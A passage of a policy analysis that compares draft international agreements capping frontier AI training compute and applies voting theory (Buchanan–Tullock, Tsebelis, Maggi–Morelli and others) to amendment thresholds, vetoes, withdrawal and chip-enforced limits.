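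### Parties without a vote

Scher and colleagues want few governments to have to approve changes because this would make the agreement most responsive and flexible. They add that the arrangement reflects where power lies, since no agreement would work without the United States and China. Other states with enough leverage could negotiate for a seat on the Council. But each new member would have a veto, so widening representation would reduce the flexibility that justifies a small Council.

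The remaining parties must obey amendments they cannot vote on. The Council must send them proposed amendments with an explanation, and they may suggest others, which the Council may ignore. The Council can also invite some of them to join its debates. Each party has a representative in the division that defines forbidden research, though the draft gives that division no voting rule. According to the commentary, amendments need "substantial support from the parties", but under the articles the support of two governments is enough.

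Most treaties avoid this problem by letting a state decline to ratify an amendment. Under the draft, a state that objects can only leave, and it must then give up its AI chips. Refusing to join would not help much, because non-members could not normally buy AI chips and would remain exposed to Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could declare itself bound without becoming a party, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

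The argument from power explains why the United States and China each need a veto, but not why the other parties' consent should not be required. Those parties would have to find hidden chips, police their own researchers and admit inspectors, and a government that resented a new threshold could do all of this slowly and badly. The draft could have required a second vote among them for amendments and left emergency orders as they are. That would have slowed lasting changes without delaying the response to a sudden danger.

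### When to relax a limit

The draft mentions possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as a long record of success in alignment research (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), but leaves the details open. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers when to lift a similar cap on training compute, signed by the NATO states and China. Finke looked at eight existing treaties or treaty regimes on weapons and the environment and found none that stated what would have to be achieved for the whole treaty to end. Their exit terms mostly cover a state that wants to leave early.

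Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria. An accurate condition is met only when the risks really have fallen, even if companies or governments try to manipulate it. A verifiable one leaves no doubt about whether it has been met. The third criterion is how much sovereignty the signatories keep, including a plausible way out, and the fourth is whether earlier treaties have used the condition successfully. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The grades are one author's qualitative judgements:

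| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events that let one state withdraw | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
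| A condition that the parties specify later | n/a | n/a | High | Medium |

Preparedness covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. It is the only option with a high grade for accuracy, but it is hard to turn into a test. Finke describes an experiment in which motivated testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a treaty had relied on the first result, its parties would have relaxed the limit too early.

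Other conditions can be manipulated. Someone who wants to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose. If lifting the limits requires a global project that includes a particular state, that state can keep them in force by staying out, which effectively gives it a veto that isn't in any voting clause.

Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The agreement would last five years, and a new organisation would use that time to propose conditions for relaxing the cap. All parties would need to approve these conditions, because some governments worry more about AI than others and an organisation acting alone might set conditions that were too strict or too lax. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. In case unanimous approval seems too unlikely, Finke mentions a variant that requires the consent of only a chosen subset of signatories.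 If that subset were the United States and China, the decision would rest with the same two governments as in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

Both texts lean towards unanimity, but a unanimity rule favours different parties in each because the default outcomes differ. The 2025 draft has no end date, so refusing an amendment leaves the cap in place, which protects cautious states. Finke's plan ends the agreement after five years unless the parties act. If E wants no cap at all, it can reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. Finke doesn't say how many parties must support an extension. If a majority were enough, E would lose most of this power, at least for two years.

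Finke also suggests that limits defined by AI capabilities might need no relaxation conditions if anyone could specify the capabilities well enough. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for evolving limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that AI companies would agree on the limits and need safeguards before each increase. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that the suggested measure, how well a model predicts text, does not account for later training by reinforcement learning. As Kaplan describes the plan, each company would adopt the limits for itself and promise not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone, so companies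 would change the limits through separate decisions rather than states changing them by vote.

### Leaving the agreement

Both texts let a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events make this necessary. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires 12 months' notice. During that year, the departing state must send its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment to places under Council-approved control or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, it can still face Protective Actions if it tries to build superintelligence.

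Finke recommends letting a signatory withdraw on four months' notice without surrendering its chips. The notice period is meant to let the signatory leave in time to stay ahead of a country outside the agreement that buys enough chips to train at the limit and begins to build a data centre. The fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale centre takes 12 months, but the quickest completed build of a frontier facility took about four. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

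A veto is weaker when members can leave easily. Suppose E wants a higher cap and A blocks it. Under Finke's terms, E can give notice, wait four months and then train whatever it likes, so A's veto delays E by four months. A may well accept a moderate increase to keep E in the agreement. Under the 2025 draft, E would lose its chips by leaving, so its threat to leave would be much weaker.

But somebody would have to make E hand them over. The draft relies on the departing state's cooperation, backed by sanctions and, as a last resort, force. It acknowledges that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The clause would be even harder to enforce against the United States or China. Finke worries that governments with no acceptable way out will break the agreement. A short notice period would at least give the other parties four months' warning.

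### The same clauses on chips

Both texts rely mainly on monitoring and on states' willingness to comply. The 2025 draft provides for monitoring mostly by inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use, with devices on the chips as one option among several. Finke assumes that no signatory can halt another's AI development, which leaves reputation as the main reason to comply.

If the parties loaded the draft's thresholds into their chips, the Council's consensus rule would become a requirement that both governments sign any change. This would strengthen the claim that consensus protects the thresholds, because neither government could exceed the limit on those chips alone. Tightening the thresholds would still require both governments to agree.

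The veto over the Technical Body would be harder to reproduce in hardware. Under the draft text, the Technical Body's decisions stand unless a Council member objects. The flexHEG check counts only consents, so a member's silence would block a change just as an objection would. To avoid this, the Technical Body could have its own key, and its updates could take effect after a few days unless a Council member signed a cancellation first. The chips would need an extra step to recognise a cancellation.

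An emergency order would need a key that could authorise only temporary changes. It would also need licences that last only days, since an owner with a new three-month licence could ignore a 30-day order. The engineers would have to decide what happens on day 31. If the chips return to the limit of 10²⁴, E can end the tightening by refusing to sign, as it can under the written terms. If the chips lock down, A can hold out for the lower limit, though this could stop its own chips as well as E's.

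B, C and D would lose their remaining influence if owners had to install updates, because their governments could no longer delay or block a new threshold at home.

Hardware enforcement would also change withdrawal, since a state's chips could still enforce the cap after it left the agreement. Scher and colleagues mention two ways to use this. Under a multilateral licensing system, the other parties could stop renewing the licences of a state that left, so whether that state surrendered its chips would no longer matter much. Alternatively, the United States and China could install switches that let either country permanently shut down the other's clusters. Each country could use its switch alone, whereas the Council controls the remote deactivation that the articles allow. If the Council needs consensus to deactivate chips, a member can protect its own, but with mutual switches one hostile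 or mistaken government could destroy the other's computing capacity.

Finke's four months' notice would have no effect on such chips unless the design let a withdrawing party lift the cap. Each government might hold a key that started a countdown, visible to all the others, and lifted the cap on its own chips after four months. The chips would also need an instruction to lift the cap when the five-year term ended. Without one, E could need the other parties' signatures to remove a cap that had legally ended.

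A chip with a reliable clock could check on its own only one of the conditions that Finke grades, the fixed date. People would have to judge whether society is better prepared or whether AI has caused an incident, and then sign an update. The parties would still have to agree on how many signatures to require.

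## Theory of how the voting threshold trades revision against commitment

Economists have often treated the choice of a voting threshold as a matter of balancing two costs. Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, consider a person who must choose a voting rule before knowing which proposals will come up. If a decision needs the agreement of K members out of N, this person expects to bear:

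- an external cost, C(K), which is the harm from decisions that others take against the person's interests. It falls as K rises and reaches zero at K = N, where every member can refuse.
- a decision cost, D(K), which is the time and effort of reaching agreement, plus the value of good agreements that the members never reach. It rises with K.

The best rule is the K that makes C(K) + D(K) smallest.

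D(K) rises steeply near unanimity. When four of five parties must agree and one asks for too much, the other three can turn to the fifth. When all five must agree, no one can be replaced, so each can hold out for most of the gain. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) models bargainers who can announce in advance that they will reject any offer below a certain level. In this model, an inefficient outcome is always possible under unanimity but not under any majority or supermajority rule.

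For a numerical example, suppose each of five parties is equally likely to support or oppose any proposed change to the cap, independently of the others. A party loses 32 units whenever a change it opposes goes through. That happens if it is opposed (probability ½) and at least K of the other four are in favour, so

C(K) = 32 × ½ × P(at least K of the other four are in favour).

The decision costs in the table are invented, but have the shape that Buchanan and Tullock describe.

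| Signatures required (K) | External cost C | Decision cost D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 2 | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

A threshold of four of five gives the smallest loss here. If an unwanted change caused a loss of only 8 units, three of five would be best, and if it caused a loss of 320, unanimity would be. Buchanan and Tullock found nothing in their analysis that singles out simple majority, and concluded that a group should use different thresholds for different kinds of decision.

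Hardware enforcement raises the external cost, because an outvoted state can't escape an amendment by declining to ratify it. The best voting threshold is therefore higher.

The example assumes that no party knows which side it will be on. Buchanan and Tullock say their analysis has little relevance where members can predict lasting coalitions and one coalition already has a clear advantage. States negotiating over AI may well be in that position. Party A already knows it is the most cautious of the five, and expects to be outvoted by parties that want higher caps much more often than by parties that want lower ones.

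### Five preferred caps on a line

Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, works out which changes can pass when the parties' positions are known by finding every policy that enough decision-makers prefer to the current one. The larger this set, the easier change is, and if it is empty, the current policy stays.

To apply this to the cap, we can express each cap as an exponent of ten, so 26 means 10²⁶ operations. In this example, A prefers a cap of 25, B 25.5, C 26, D 26.5 and E 27. Each half step is a factor of about 3.2. Each party supports whichever of two caps is closer to its own preference, so the vote depends on the midpoint between the current cap and the proposed one. If the cap is 27 and someone proposes 26.2, the midpoint is 26.6. A, B, C and D prefer caps below that and vote in favour, while E votes against.

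| Cap in force | New caps that pass with 3 of 5 | With 4 of 5 | With 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | None | None | None |
| 26.5 | Between 25.5 and 26.5 | None | None |
| 27 | Between 25 and 27 | Between 26 and 27 | None |
| 28 | Between 24 and 28 | Between 25 and 28 | Between 26 and 28 |

Under three of five, C's vote decides every proposal. Under four of five, B's vote decides whether the cap can rise and D's whether it can fall, so no change passes while the cap is between 25.5 and 26.5. Under unanimity, A's vote decides whether the cap can rise and E's whether it can fall, so no change passes while it is between 25 and 27, a hundredfold range.

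Suppose news of the serious accident in the earlier example lowers every party's preferred cap by 1.2, so that E now wants 25.8. The proposal to cut the cap from 26 to 25 still fails under unanimity, because 25.8 is closer to 26 than to 25. But E would accept a cut to 25.7, which would halve the permitted computation. Unanimity therefore allows some response to the accident, but only as much as the least worried party will accept.

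Slow changes also matter. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in computing needs. If every party wants to hold ability constant, this fall lowers each party's preferred cap by about 0.48 a year. Starting from a cap of 26, three parties would support a small cut almost at once, four after about 13 months, and all five after about 25 months.

The party that drafts an update also has power, because the others can only sign the exact file or refuse. Tsebelis shows that whoever makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer can pick its favourite among all the policies that would pass. With a cap of 27 and a three-of-five rule, A could propose a cap just above 25 and pass it with the votes of B and C, while D would propose 26.5. The two caps differ by a factor of about 30. A higher threshold limits the drafter as well as the majority. Under a four-of-five rule, A could get the cap no lower than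 just above 26, about a third of what D would propose.

### Commitment against temptation

A party may support a cap today but, for predictable reasons, want to break it later. For instance, once its rivals have closed their largest training programmes, a slightly higher cap might give it a lead. Economists call a plan dynamically inconsistent if it is best when made but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. The standard example is a central bank that promises low inflation and is then tempted to boost employment with a burst of higher inflation. People expect this, so they don't believe the promise. As a remedy, the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that governments appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than most people do.

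*Committees with supermajority voting yield commitment with flexibility* (Dal Bó, 2006) shows that some supermajority rule leads a committee to choose exactly what Rogoff's ideal central banker would have chosen. The result assumes that the committee is large, that its members are appointed at random and vote after seeing an economic shock, and that the members can be put in a consistent order of preference (single crossing). Dal Bó's earlier working paper, *Supermajority voting rules* (2002), attributes the effect to a bias towards the status quo. A supermajority rule makes it harder to leave the current policy, but the required number of members can still vote for change after a large enough shock.

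The five preferred caps show roughly how this works. Suppose the cap is 26 and temptation raises every party's preferred cap by 0.4. Under a three-of-five rule, C has the deciding vote and now wants 26.4, so the cap goes up. Under a four-of-five rule, B has the deciding vote and wants only 25.9, so B refuses. If real progress in safety instead raises every preferred cap by 0.8, B wants 26.3 and will agree to any cap up to almost 26.6. But the four-of-five rule filters changes by size, not merit, so it lets a strong temptation through and blocks a modest but well-founded correction.

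According to Dal Bó, the best supermajority is higher when the inconsistency is more severe, when members' preferences are more alike, and when the economy is less volatile. Similar preferences call for a higher threshold because, if B wanted nearly the same cap as C, giving B the deciding vote would add almost no protection. In an AI agreement, the temptation to defect could be strong, which favours a high threshold, but the technology changes fast, which favours a low one.

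Five governments are also a poor match for a large, randomly appointed committee, in which the deciding voter's preferences are predictable. With only five states, one election in B could change those preferences completely.

Another of Dal Bó's results applies more easily here. A committee that chooses its own threshold by simple majority picks the supermajority that its median member prefers, or simple majority if there is no temptation. Repairing faulty firmware offers little temptation, which is another reason to require fewer signatures for a repair than for a new cap.

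*Committees as Substitutes for Commitment* (Riboni, 2010) finds a different source of commitment in the default outcome. The committee negotiates repeatedly, and its last agreement stays in force until it reaches another. If members have different preferences, a decision-maker who joins the committee but keeps strong control over what the committee votes on can commit to a policy that it could not keep to alone. An earlier version, *Time Consistency in Dynamic Bargaining* (Riboni, 2004), finds that the commitment may hold even when every member would gain from breaking it once.

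A small example suggests why. Suppose the cap is 26, and E drafts every proposal but needs C's signature. This year both would gain from 27, but C will want 26 again next year. If C signs, 27 becomes the default, and E, which always prefers 27, will never propose lowering it. C therefore refuses. If E shared C's long-run preference, C could trust E to lower the cap again and would sign.

An expiry date could remove this discipline. If a higher cap ran for three months and the chips then reverted to a cap of 26, C could accept the temporary gain without fear of being stuck with the higher cap. An agreement whose policies lapse would therefore need another source of credibility.

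The discipline that holds a committee to its promises also makes it slow to revise them when the facts change. In *The Dynamic (In)efficiency of Monetary Policy by Committee* (2007), members with different preferences who care about the future tend to stay near the last agreed interest rate even when moving would be more efficient. The model helps explain why the most common decision by central banks is to leave rates unchanged.

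### When another veto changes nothing

Adding a veto holder does not always make policy harder to change. In the five-party example, if A and E both have vetoes, giving vetoes to B, C and D as well makes no difference, because any change that suits both A and E also suits everyone between them. Tsebelis calls the extra veto holders "absorbed". A simple majority rule with vetoes for A and E therefore blocks exactly the same changes as unanimity. The difficulty of changing policy depends on how far apart the outermost veto holders are, and a cap between their two preferences cannot be changed.

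If only C and D have vetoes under simple majority, the frozen range runs from 26 to 26.5. Giving E a veto too raises the upper end to 27, while giving one to B moves the lower end down to 25.5.

Tsebelis's example from France shows that the same veto can matter at some times and not at others. The French president can refuse to sign government ordinances, but this power makes no practical difference when the president and the parliamentary majority belong to the same camp. When François Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign, and the majority had to pass the measures through parliament as ordinary laws.

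This qualifies the objection to enlarging the Executive Council in the draft by Scher and colleagues. In theory, a third member whose preferred cap lay between those of the United States and China would not reduce flexibility. But the agreement would also cover inspections, access to chips and exemptions for safe uses, and Tsebelis's condition is stricter when there are several issues. The newcomer is absorbed only if its position lies within the set of policies that the existing veto holders could not all agree to change. For two veto holders with simple preferences, that set is the straight line between their positions, and few states would be exactly on it. Even an absorbed member can lose its key, or withhold its signature to win a concession on something else.

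Removing vetoes can make it much easier to pass laws. Governments in the European Community used to decide by unanimity in practice, even where the rules allowed a qualified majority. After they signed the Single European Act, which introduced qualified majority voting in the Council of Ministers, they passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years. Tsebelis attributes this to the change from many veto holders to one collective body. But the governments had signed the act because they wanted a single market, so the voting rule probably explains only part of this.

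When some approvers are absent, a larger share of the rest must agree, which can give each of them a veto that nobody agreed to. Tsebelis notes that if a quarter of the European Parliament is missing, a measure that needs a majority of all members needs two thirds of those present. For chips, if a fraction a of the approvers never respond, a k-of-n rule requires a share of (k/n)/(1 − a) from the rest. If one of five approvers is silent, a four-of-five rule requires all of the other four to agree, so each has a veto. A three-of-five rule requires only three of those four, so no single approver can block the change.

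### The rule for changing the rule

A voting threshold protects a party only while that threshold remains in force. Until 2000, California required a two-thirds vote to pass school bonds, but voters could change that requirement by simple majority. That year they lowered it to 55%, with 53.4% in favour.

Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, use this case to illustrate their theory of which voting rules survive. In their terms, a rule that requires s votes is self-stable if fewer than s voters prefer any one alternative rule to it. If the group uses a separate threshold S for changing the rule, fewer than S voters must prefer any one alternative.

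In their model, voters choose a rule before they know which changes they will want. Each voter has a known probability of supporting a change, and gains one unit if the outcome is the one they wanted and nothing otherwise. When everyone has the same probability, all prefer simple majority, even if that probability is low. Only voters who are less likely than the others to support a change want a high threshold, because only they expect to be in the minority it protects.

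Some groups have no self-stable rule. Barberà and Jackson give an example with five voters. Three support change with probability ½, the fourth with probability 3/8 and the fifth with probability 3/16. The first three prefer a threshold of two votes, the fourth prefers three and the fifth prefers four. If the threshold is two, the fourth and fifth voters can raise it to three, but the first three can then lower it back to two. Barberà and Jackson prove that a self-stable rule always exists if the group excludes thresholds below a simple majority.

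Suppose that, of five parties, A and B each support a higher cap with probability 0.1, and C, D and E each support it with probability 0.9. Under the model's assumptions, A and B would most like a threshold of four signatures for raising the cap. C, D and E would most like the lowest threshold allowed, which is three if the agreement rules out anything lower. A threshold of four survives if changing it also takes four signatures, because only three parties want to lower it. If changing it takes only three, C, D and E will cut it to three and then raise the cap whenever they agree. But the model counts an unwanted rise and a missed one as equally bad. A party that feared a dangerous AI model far more than a delay might insist on unanimity.

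In the model, using a simple majority for ordinary decisions and unanimity for changing the threshold is self-stable for every group. This combination would settle the voting rule permanently, but C, D and E could still raise the cap without A and B. Requiring four of five votes to change the cap, and unanimity to change the threshold, would also last unless another threshold suited all five parties better.

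*Collective Commitment* (Roessler, Shelegia and Strulovici, 2018) studies groups that could bind themselves to a future policy to avoid a bad outcome. If power is distributed the same way when they commit as when they make the later decisions, any commitment they can agree on leads to the same result as no commitment. Time-inconsistent preferences are an exception. So a promise by three parties to keep a cap adds little if the same three could abandon it later, unless they are guarding against a temptation they already expect.

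These models also assume that the losers of a vote obey the result, an assumption Maggi and Morelli drop in their work on voting in international organisations.

### Harder to loosen than to tighten

If raising the cap in the line example takes four signatures and lowering it takes three, then B's vote decides increases and C's vote decides cuts. The cap is then frozen only if it lies between 25.5 and 26. If raising it takes all five signatures, the frozen range is 25 to 26.

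Research on public spending offers some support for making limits harder to loosen. Arawatari and Ono (2026), in *Optimal Supermajority Threshold for Suspending Fiscal Rules*, model a governing party that may lose power and therefore borrows to secure the spending it prefers. They find that a parliament should need more than a simple majority to suspend a limit on spending. *Mechanisms for the Control of Fiscal Deficits* finds that requiring a supermajority for deficits can, under certain conditions, do better than either a strict rule or no rule. But when the governing majority is already large, bargaining for the extra votes can distort spending and leave people worse off. Similarly, C, D and E might offer B a favour unrelated to safety in return for its signature on a higher cap.

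Developers can't withdraw a model once they have published it, which strengthens the case for requiring a supermajority to raise the cap. Moldovanu and Rosar, in *Brexit: Dynamic Voting with an Irreversible Option*, compare voting rules for a repeated choice between a reversible option and an irreversible one. Requiring a supermajority for the irreversible option works better than simple majority, but a supermajority threshold that is too low can still perform very badly. A raised cap can be lowered again, so the comparison applies only to models that developers train and release while the raised cap is in force.

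E could use Buchanan and Tullock to argue the opposite. They recommend something close to unanimity for decisions that take away established rights, such as a change in the permitted use of someone's land. A lower cap takes away permission to use data centres that E has already paid for. In the cost table, a party that would lose 320 units from one kind of change and 32 from another wants five signatures for the first and four for the second. A would lose more from a higher cap, and E from a lower one. The theory therefore gives each party a reason to want a higher threshold for the change that would hurt it more, and the choice between their positions depends on how likely and how harmful each mistake would be.

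The main practical objection to making loosening harder is that it can make a mistaken restriction permanent. Suppose an alarm lowers every party's preferred cap by 1.2, and three parties cut the cap from 26 to 24.8, which is what C now wants. The alarm then proves false and preferences return to normal. If raising the cap takes four signatures, it can return to 26, because B will support that. If it takes five, A must also sign, and A will accept nothing above 25.2, about a sixth of the old cap.

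A smaller mistake can be harder to correct. If the alarm lowers preferences by only 0.4, three parties cut the cap to 25.6. When the alarm passes, B will refuse any increase because it prefers 25.5. The cap then stays at about 40% of its old level under the four-signature rule, although the larger error would have been corrected under the same rule.

The parties could reduce this risk by making new restrictions temporary. Three signatures might lower the cap for a year, and keeping it there longer would take a fourth. After a false alarm, the old cap would return without a vote. After a real accident, A, B, C and D could make the cut last, but E could restore the old cap by persuading just one of them not to sign.

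Another option is to match the threshold to the size of the change. Gersbach and Pachl, in *Flexible Majority Rules for Central Banks*, propose requiring a larger majority for a larger change in interest rates within a given period, and find that this does better than simple majority. An AI agreement might let three parties double the cap in any one year but require all five to raise it tenfold. The guarantee processor would have to add up the increases during the year. Otherwise, three parties could reach a tenfold rise by doubling the cap several times.

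Requiring a second vote at a later date can substitute for requiring more signatures. Moldovanu and Rosar find that requiring a majority or supermajority in two consecutive periods avoids the worst failures of a single vote without needing an exactly chosen threshold. If raising the cap took four signatures this year and four again next year, a temptation that lasted a few months would not raise it, and A alone could not block a lasting change of view. But the parties would have to wait a year for every increase, including one they needed to train a defensive model.

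## Theory of whether states would join, comply and stay

Most international organisations can't force an outvoted government to comply, so a vote settles a question only if the losing states accept the result. Maggi and Morelli (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, study which voting rule works best when states are free to ignore a vote they lost. They find that unanimity works best under a wide range of conditions, even where majority rule would serve the same states better if someone could enforce it.

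In the working version of their paper, Maggi and Morelli (2003) model N states that repeatedly decide whether to make a joint change. The change works only if all N take part, and each then receives a benefit B. Taking part costs a supporter θL, which is less than B, and an opponent θH, which is more than B. Each state learns its own cost, votes, and then decides whether to take part. The states choose the voting rule in advance, when each is equally likely to become a supporter or an opponent.

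If someone can enforce the vote, the best rule is to act whenever the supporters' total gain is at least as large as the opponents' total loss. The number of votes needed is (θH − B)/(θH − θL) × N, rounded up, which is usually short of unanimity. If nobody can enforce it and there is only one decision, opponents never take part, so the only changes that work are those everyone supports. When decisions recur, an outvoted state may comply to protect future cooperation. It does so if

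θH − B ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × U(q).

The left side is what the state saves by refusing. On the right, U(q) is a state's average gain per decision when q votes are required, and δ is the weight it gives to the next decision relative to this one. In the model, a single refusal ends cooperation for good. Maggi and Morelli think expelling the offender would be a more believable punishment, and it would deter refusal equally well.

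Suppose each of five parties supports any proposed change with probability ½, independently of the others. If the change passes, each supporter gains 1 and each opponent loses 1.

| Votes required | Average gain per decision | δ needed for outvoted states to comply |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.19 | At least 0.84 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.13 | At least 0.89 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03 | Any |

A three-of-five rule is worth six times as much as unanimity, but it works only if the parties care enough about future decisions. A compromise of four of five is no safer, because an outvoted state saves just as much by refusing to comply and has less future cooperation to lose. In the model, the best rule is therefore always either unanimity or the rule that would be best if compliance could be enforced.

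Frequent decisions make majority rule easier to sustain. If governments value next year's decision at 80% of this year's, annual votes give a discount factor (δ) of 0.8, which is too low to sustain a three-of-five rule. Quarterly votes on equally important matters give about 0.95, which is high enough. Chip policies that expire every three months would produce frequent votes, although most updates would matter less than a change to the cap.

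Similar preferences also help, because they make future cooperation more valuable. In Dal Bó's model, the best threshold is higher when members are similar, but that threshold guards against a temptation they share, and the model assumes that outvoted members always obey. Maggi and Morelli also find that a group may do best with unanimity on sensitive matters and majority rule on technical ones, as in the European Union. A state outvoted on a firmware repair would gain little by refusing it, but one outvoted on the cap might gain a great deal. Paying the outvoted states can make majority rule workable in more cases, but the winners may refuse to pay, and some states that support a change may vote against it to collect the money.

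### When chips enforce the vote

If owners must install updates and the mechanism holds, E can't ignore a vote to lower the cap. The compliance condition no longer applies to that decision, so a three-of-five rule could work even among governments that care little about the future. This is a strong theoretical argument for majority voting on chip-enforced limits.

Chips control only computations, so an outvoted state could still turn away inspectors, hide chips or make unrestricted ones. Maggi and Morelli's main model also assumes that one state's refusal ruins the change for everyone. In an AI agreement, an outvoted state could break the rules and still benefit from the other parties' caution, so it might be more tempted to break them than the model implies.

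Enforcement also makes joining riskier. Suppose E expects to support a share s of proposed changes, while the other four still support each one with probability ½. Under three of five, a change that E supports needs two of the other four votes, which has a probability of 11/16. A change that E opposes needs three of the four, with a probability of 5/16. E's average gain is therefore

11/16 × s − 5/16 × (1 − s).

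Suppose five states vote on amendments, and each of the other four is equally likely to support or oppose a proposal that state E wants or dislikes, independently of the rest. Let s be the share of proposals that E wants, and count the benefit of a wanted change as 1 and the harm of an unwanted one as −1. Under unanimity, E's expected gain per proposal is s/16, because E can block any change it dislikes but needs all four other states to agree to a change it wants. E does better under majority rule if s is above one third. If an unwanted change harms E three times as much as a wanted one helps it, s must be above 60%.

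*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* predicts that major states would insist on a veto unless they were unsure who would be outvoted. In this example, E can expect to oppose well over half of all proposals and still prefer majority rule, but only if the stakes are even.

Reliable enforcement can also delay the original deal. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) models states that first bargain over terms and then have to keep to them. When states expect to deal with each other for a long time, an agreement is easier to enforce, but they also have more reason to hold out for better terms. If chips will keep a cap in force until all five parties sign a new one, E may think it worth delaying for years to start at 10²⁷ instead of 10²⁶. Short policy lifetimes would make each negotiation matter less.

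### A right to leave instead of a veto

Huysmans (2018), in *Heterogeneity, Vetoes and Exit Clauses in Federal Systems*, models a union in which a majority can pass measures that benefit it at a minority's expense. The majority takes as much as it can without driving the minority out. Suppose the original terms are worth 3 to E and 10 to the other four together, and that leaving without a right to do so would cost E 5. If the parties' preferences differ enough, the results are:

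| E's protection | Most the others can take from E | E's final gain | The others' final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | −5 | 18 |
| Free right to leave | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| Veto | 0 | 3 | 10 |

E would refuse to join without either a veto or a right to leave. It prefers the veto, but the others prefer to give it the right to leave. If no measure could ever make E worse off by more than 3, it would need neither.

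Hardware enforcement increases what a state loses by leaving, because its chips may go on enforcing the cap after it has left. If that loss rose from 5 to 20, E's result without protection would fall from −5 to −20, and its veto would be worth correspondingly more. A state may also be unable to leave gradually by making unrestricted chips. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, no single state has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips, and the parties could deliberately keep it that way. Doing so would make the agreement last longer but give each state a stronger reason to demand a veto before signing.

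The European Community's early history suggests that states do make such demands. Between 1958 and the mid-1970s, Community law became more binding while governments tightened their control over Community decisions. Weiler, in *The Transformation of Europe*, links the two trends, arguing that governments wanted more say in making rules once they could no longer escape unwelcome ones. *Not dead yet. Revisiting the ‘Luxembourg Veto’ and its Foundations* (2017) gives almost the opposite explanation for the veto that followed the Luxembourg Compromise of 1966, which is that the Community lacked the authority to impose majority decisions on members whose fundamental interests were at stake. Chip enforcement would make rules harder to escape, which would strengthen Weiler's reason for a veto and weaken the other.

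The European Union later added a right to leave. Its members drafted the clause in 2002 and 2003, after moving to majority voting and shortly before ten rather different countries joined. Huysmans finds this timing consistent with the model. An analysis of 94 delegates' positions at the drafting convention also links differences between members to support for the clause.

A right to leave makes the agreement less reliable for those who stay. Huysmans cites earlier work by Bordignon and Brusco showing that members may do better without an exit clause if the union's benefits depend on its expected permanence. This applies to an AI cap, since A gives up its own training runs in exchange for lasting restraint by E. The draft AI agreements set widely different terms for leaving, from four months' notice in Finke's draft to a duty to surrender chips.

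In Huysmans's model, E can't extract concessions just by threatening to leave, because everyone knows how much it gains by staying. Real governments know much less about each other. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* reports that major powers increasingly use vetoes and exit clauses, and that declining powers abuse such rules for extortion. It still suggests special veto rights to keep the most important states in.

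### Extra votes for reluctant states

States have different reasons to stay out, so they may need different inducements to join. Macé and Treibich, in *Inducing Cooperation through Weighted Voting and Veto Power*, find that if the only difficulty is getting states to take part, the best rule gives extra votes to those with the least incentive to cooperate. If the organisation also can't enforce its decisions, some members may need a veto. The Aix-Marseille School of Economics' summary of this research (AMSE, 2019) gives the permanent members of the UN Security Council as examples.

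This suggests that chip enforcement could let the parties replace some vetoes with extra votes. If E had two of the six votes, the other parties had one each, and a change needed four votes, E and any one other party could block it. Huysmans's result is less favourable because in that model the majority always pushes the minority to its limit. Extra votes would probably satisfy a state that expects to win a fair share of decisions, but not one that expects the majority to exploit it.

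*Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations* (Caro-Burnett, 2020) extends Maggi and Morelli's model to unequal members. When the founders' welfare gets all or nearly all the weight, the best rule under some conditions gives voting power to only some states, much as the Security Council does. This explains how powerful states might design such a council, but it does not show that the arrangement is good for everyone else.

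### When cheating pays

An appendix to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* models whether a state inside an agreement would secretly break it. There are two states or blocs. If one defects and the other finds out, both abandon the agreement and race to develop AI. The model uses four quantities:

- U(C) is the value of continued cooperation, set at 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe.
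- P(doom) is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe for both sides.
- P(W|D) is the probability that a state wins the race if it defects first.

Losing the race counts as 0, the same as a catastrophe. Cooperation is stable if defecting is worth less than cooperating:

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

If U(W) = 1.5 and P(doom) = 0.1, a state does better by complying as long as P(W|D), its chance of winning if it cheats, is below 1/(1.5 × 0.9) = 0.74. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only at odds of about three to one or better. If U(W) is 2, the limit falls to 0.56, which is little more than an even chance. With U(W) still at 2, raising P(doom) to 0.33 would bring the limit back to about 0.75.

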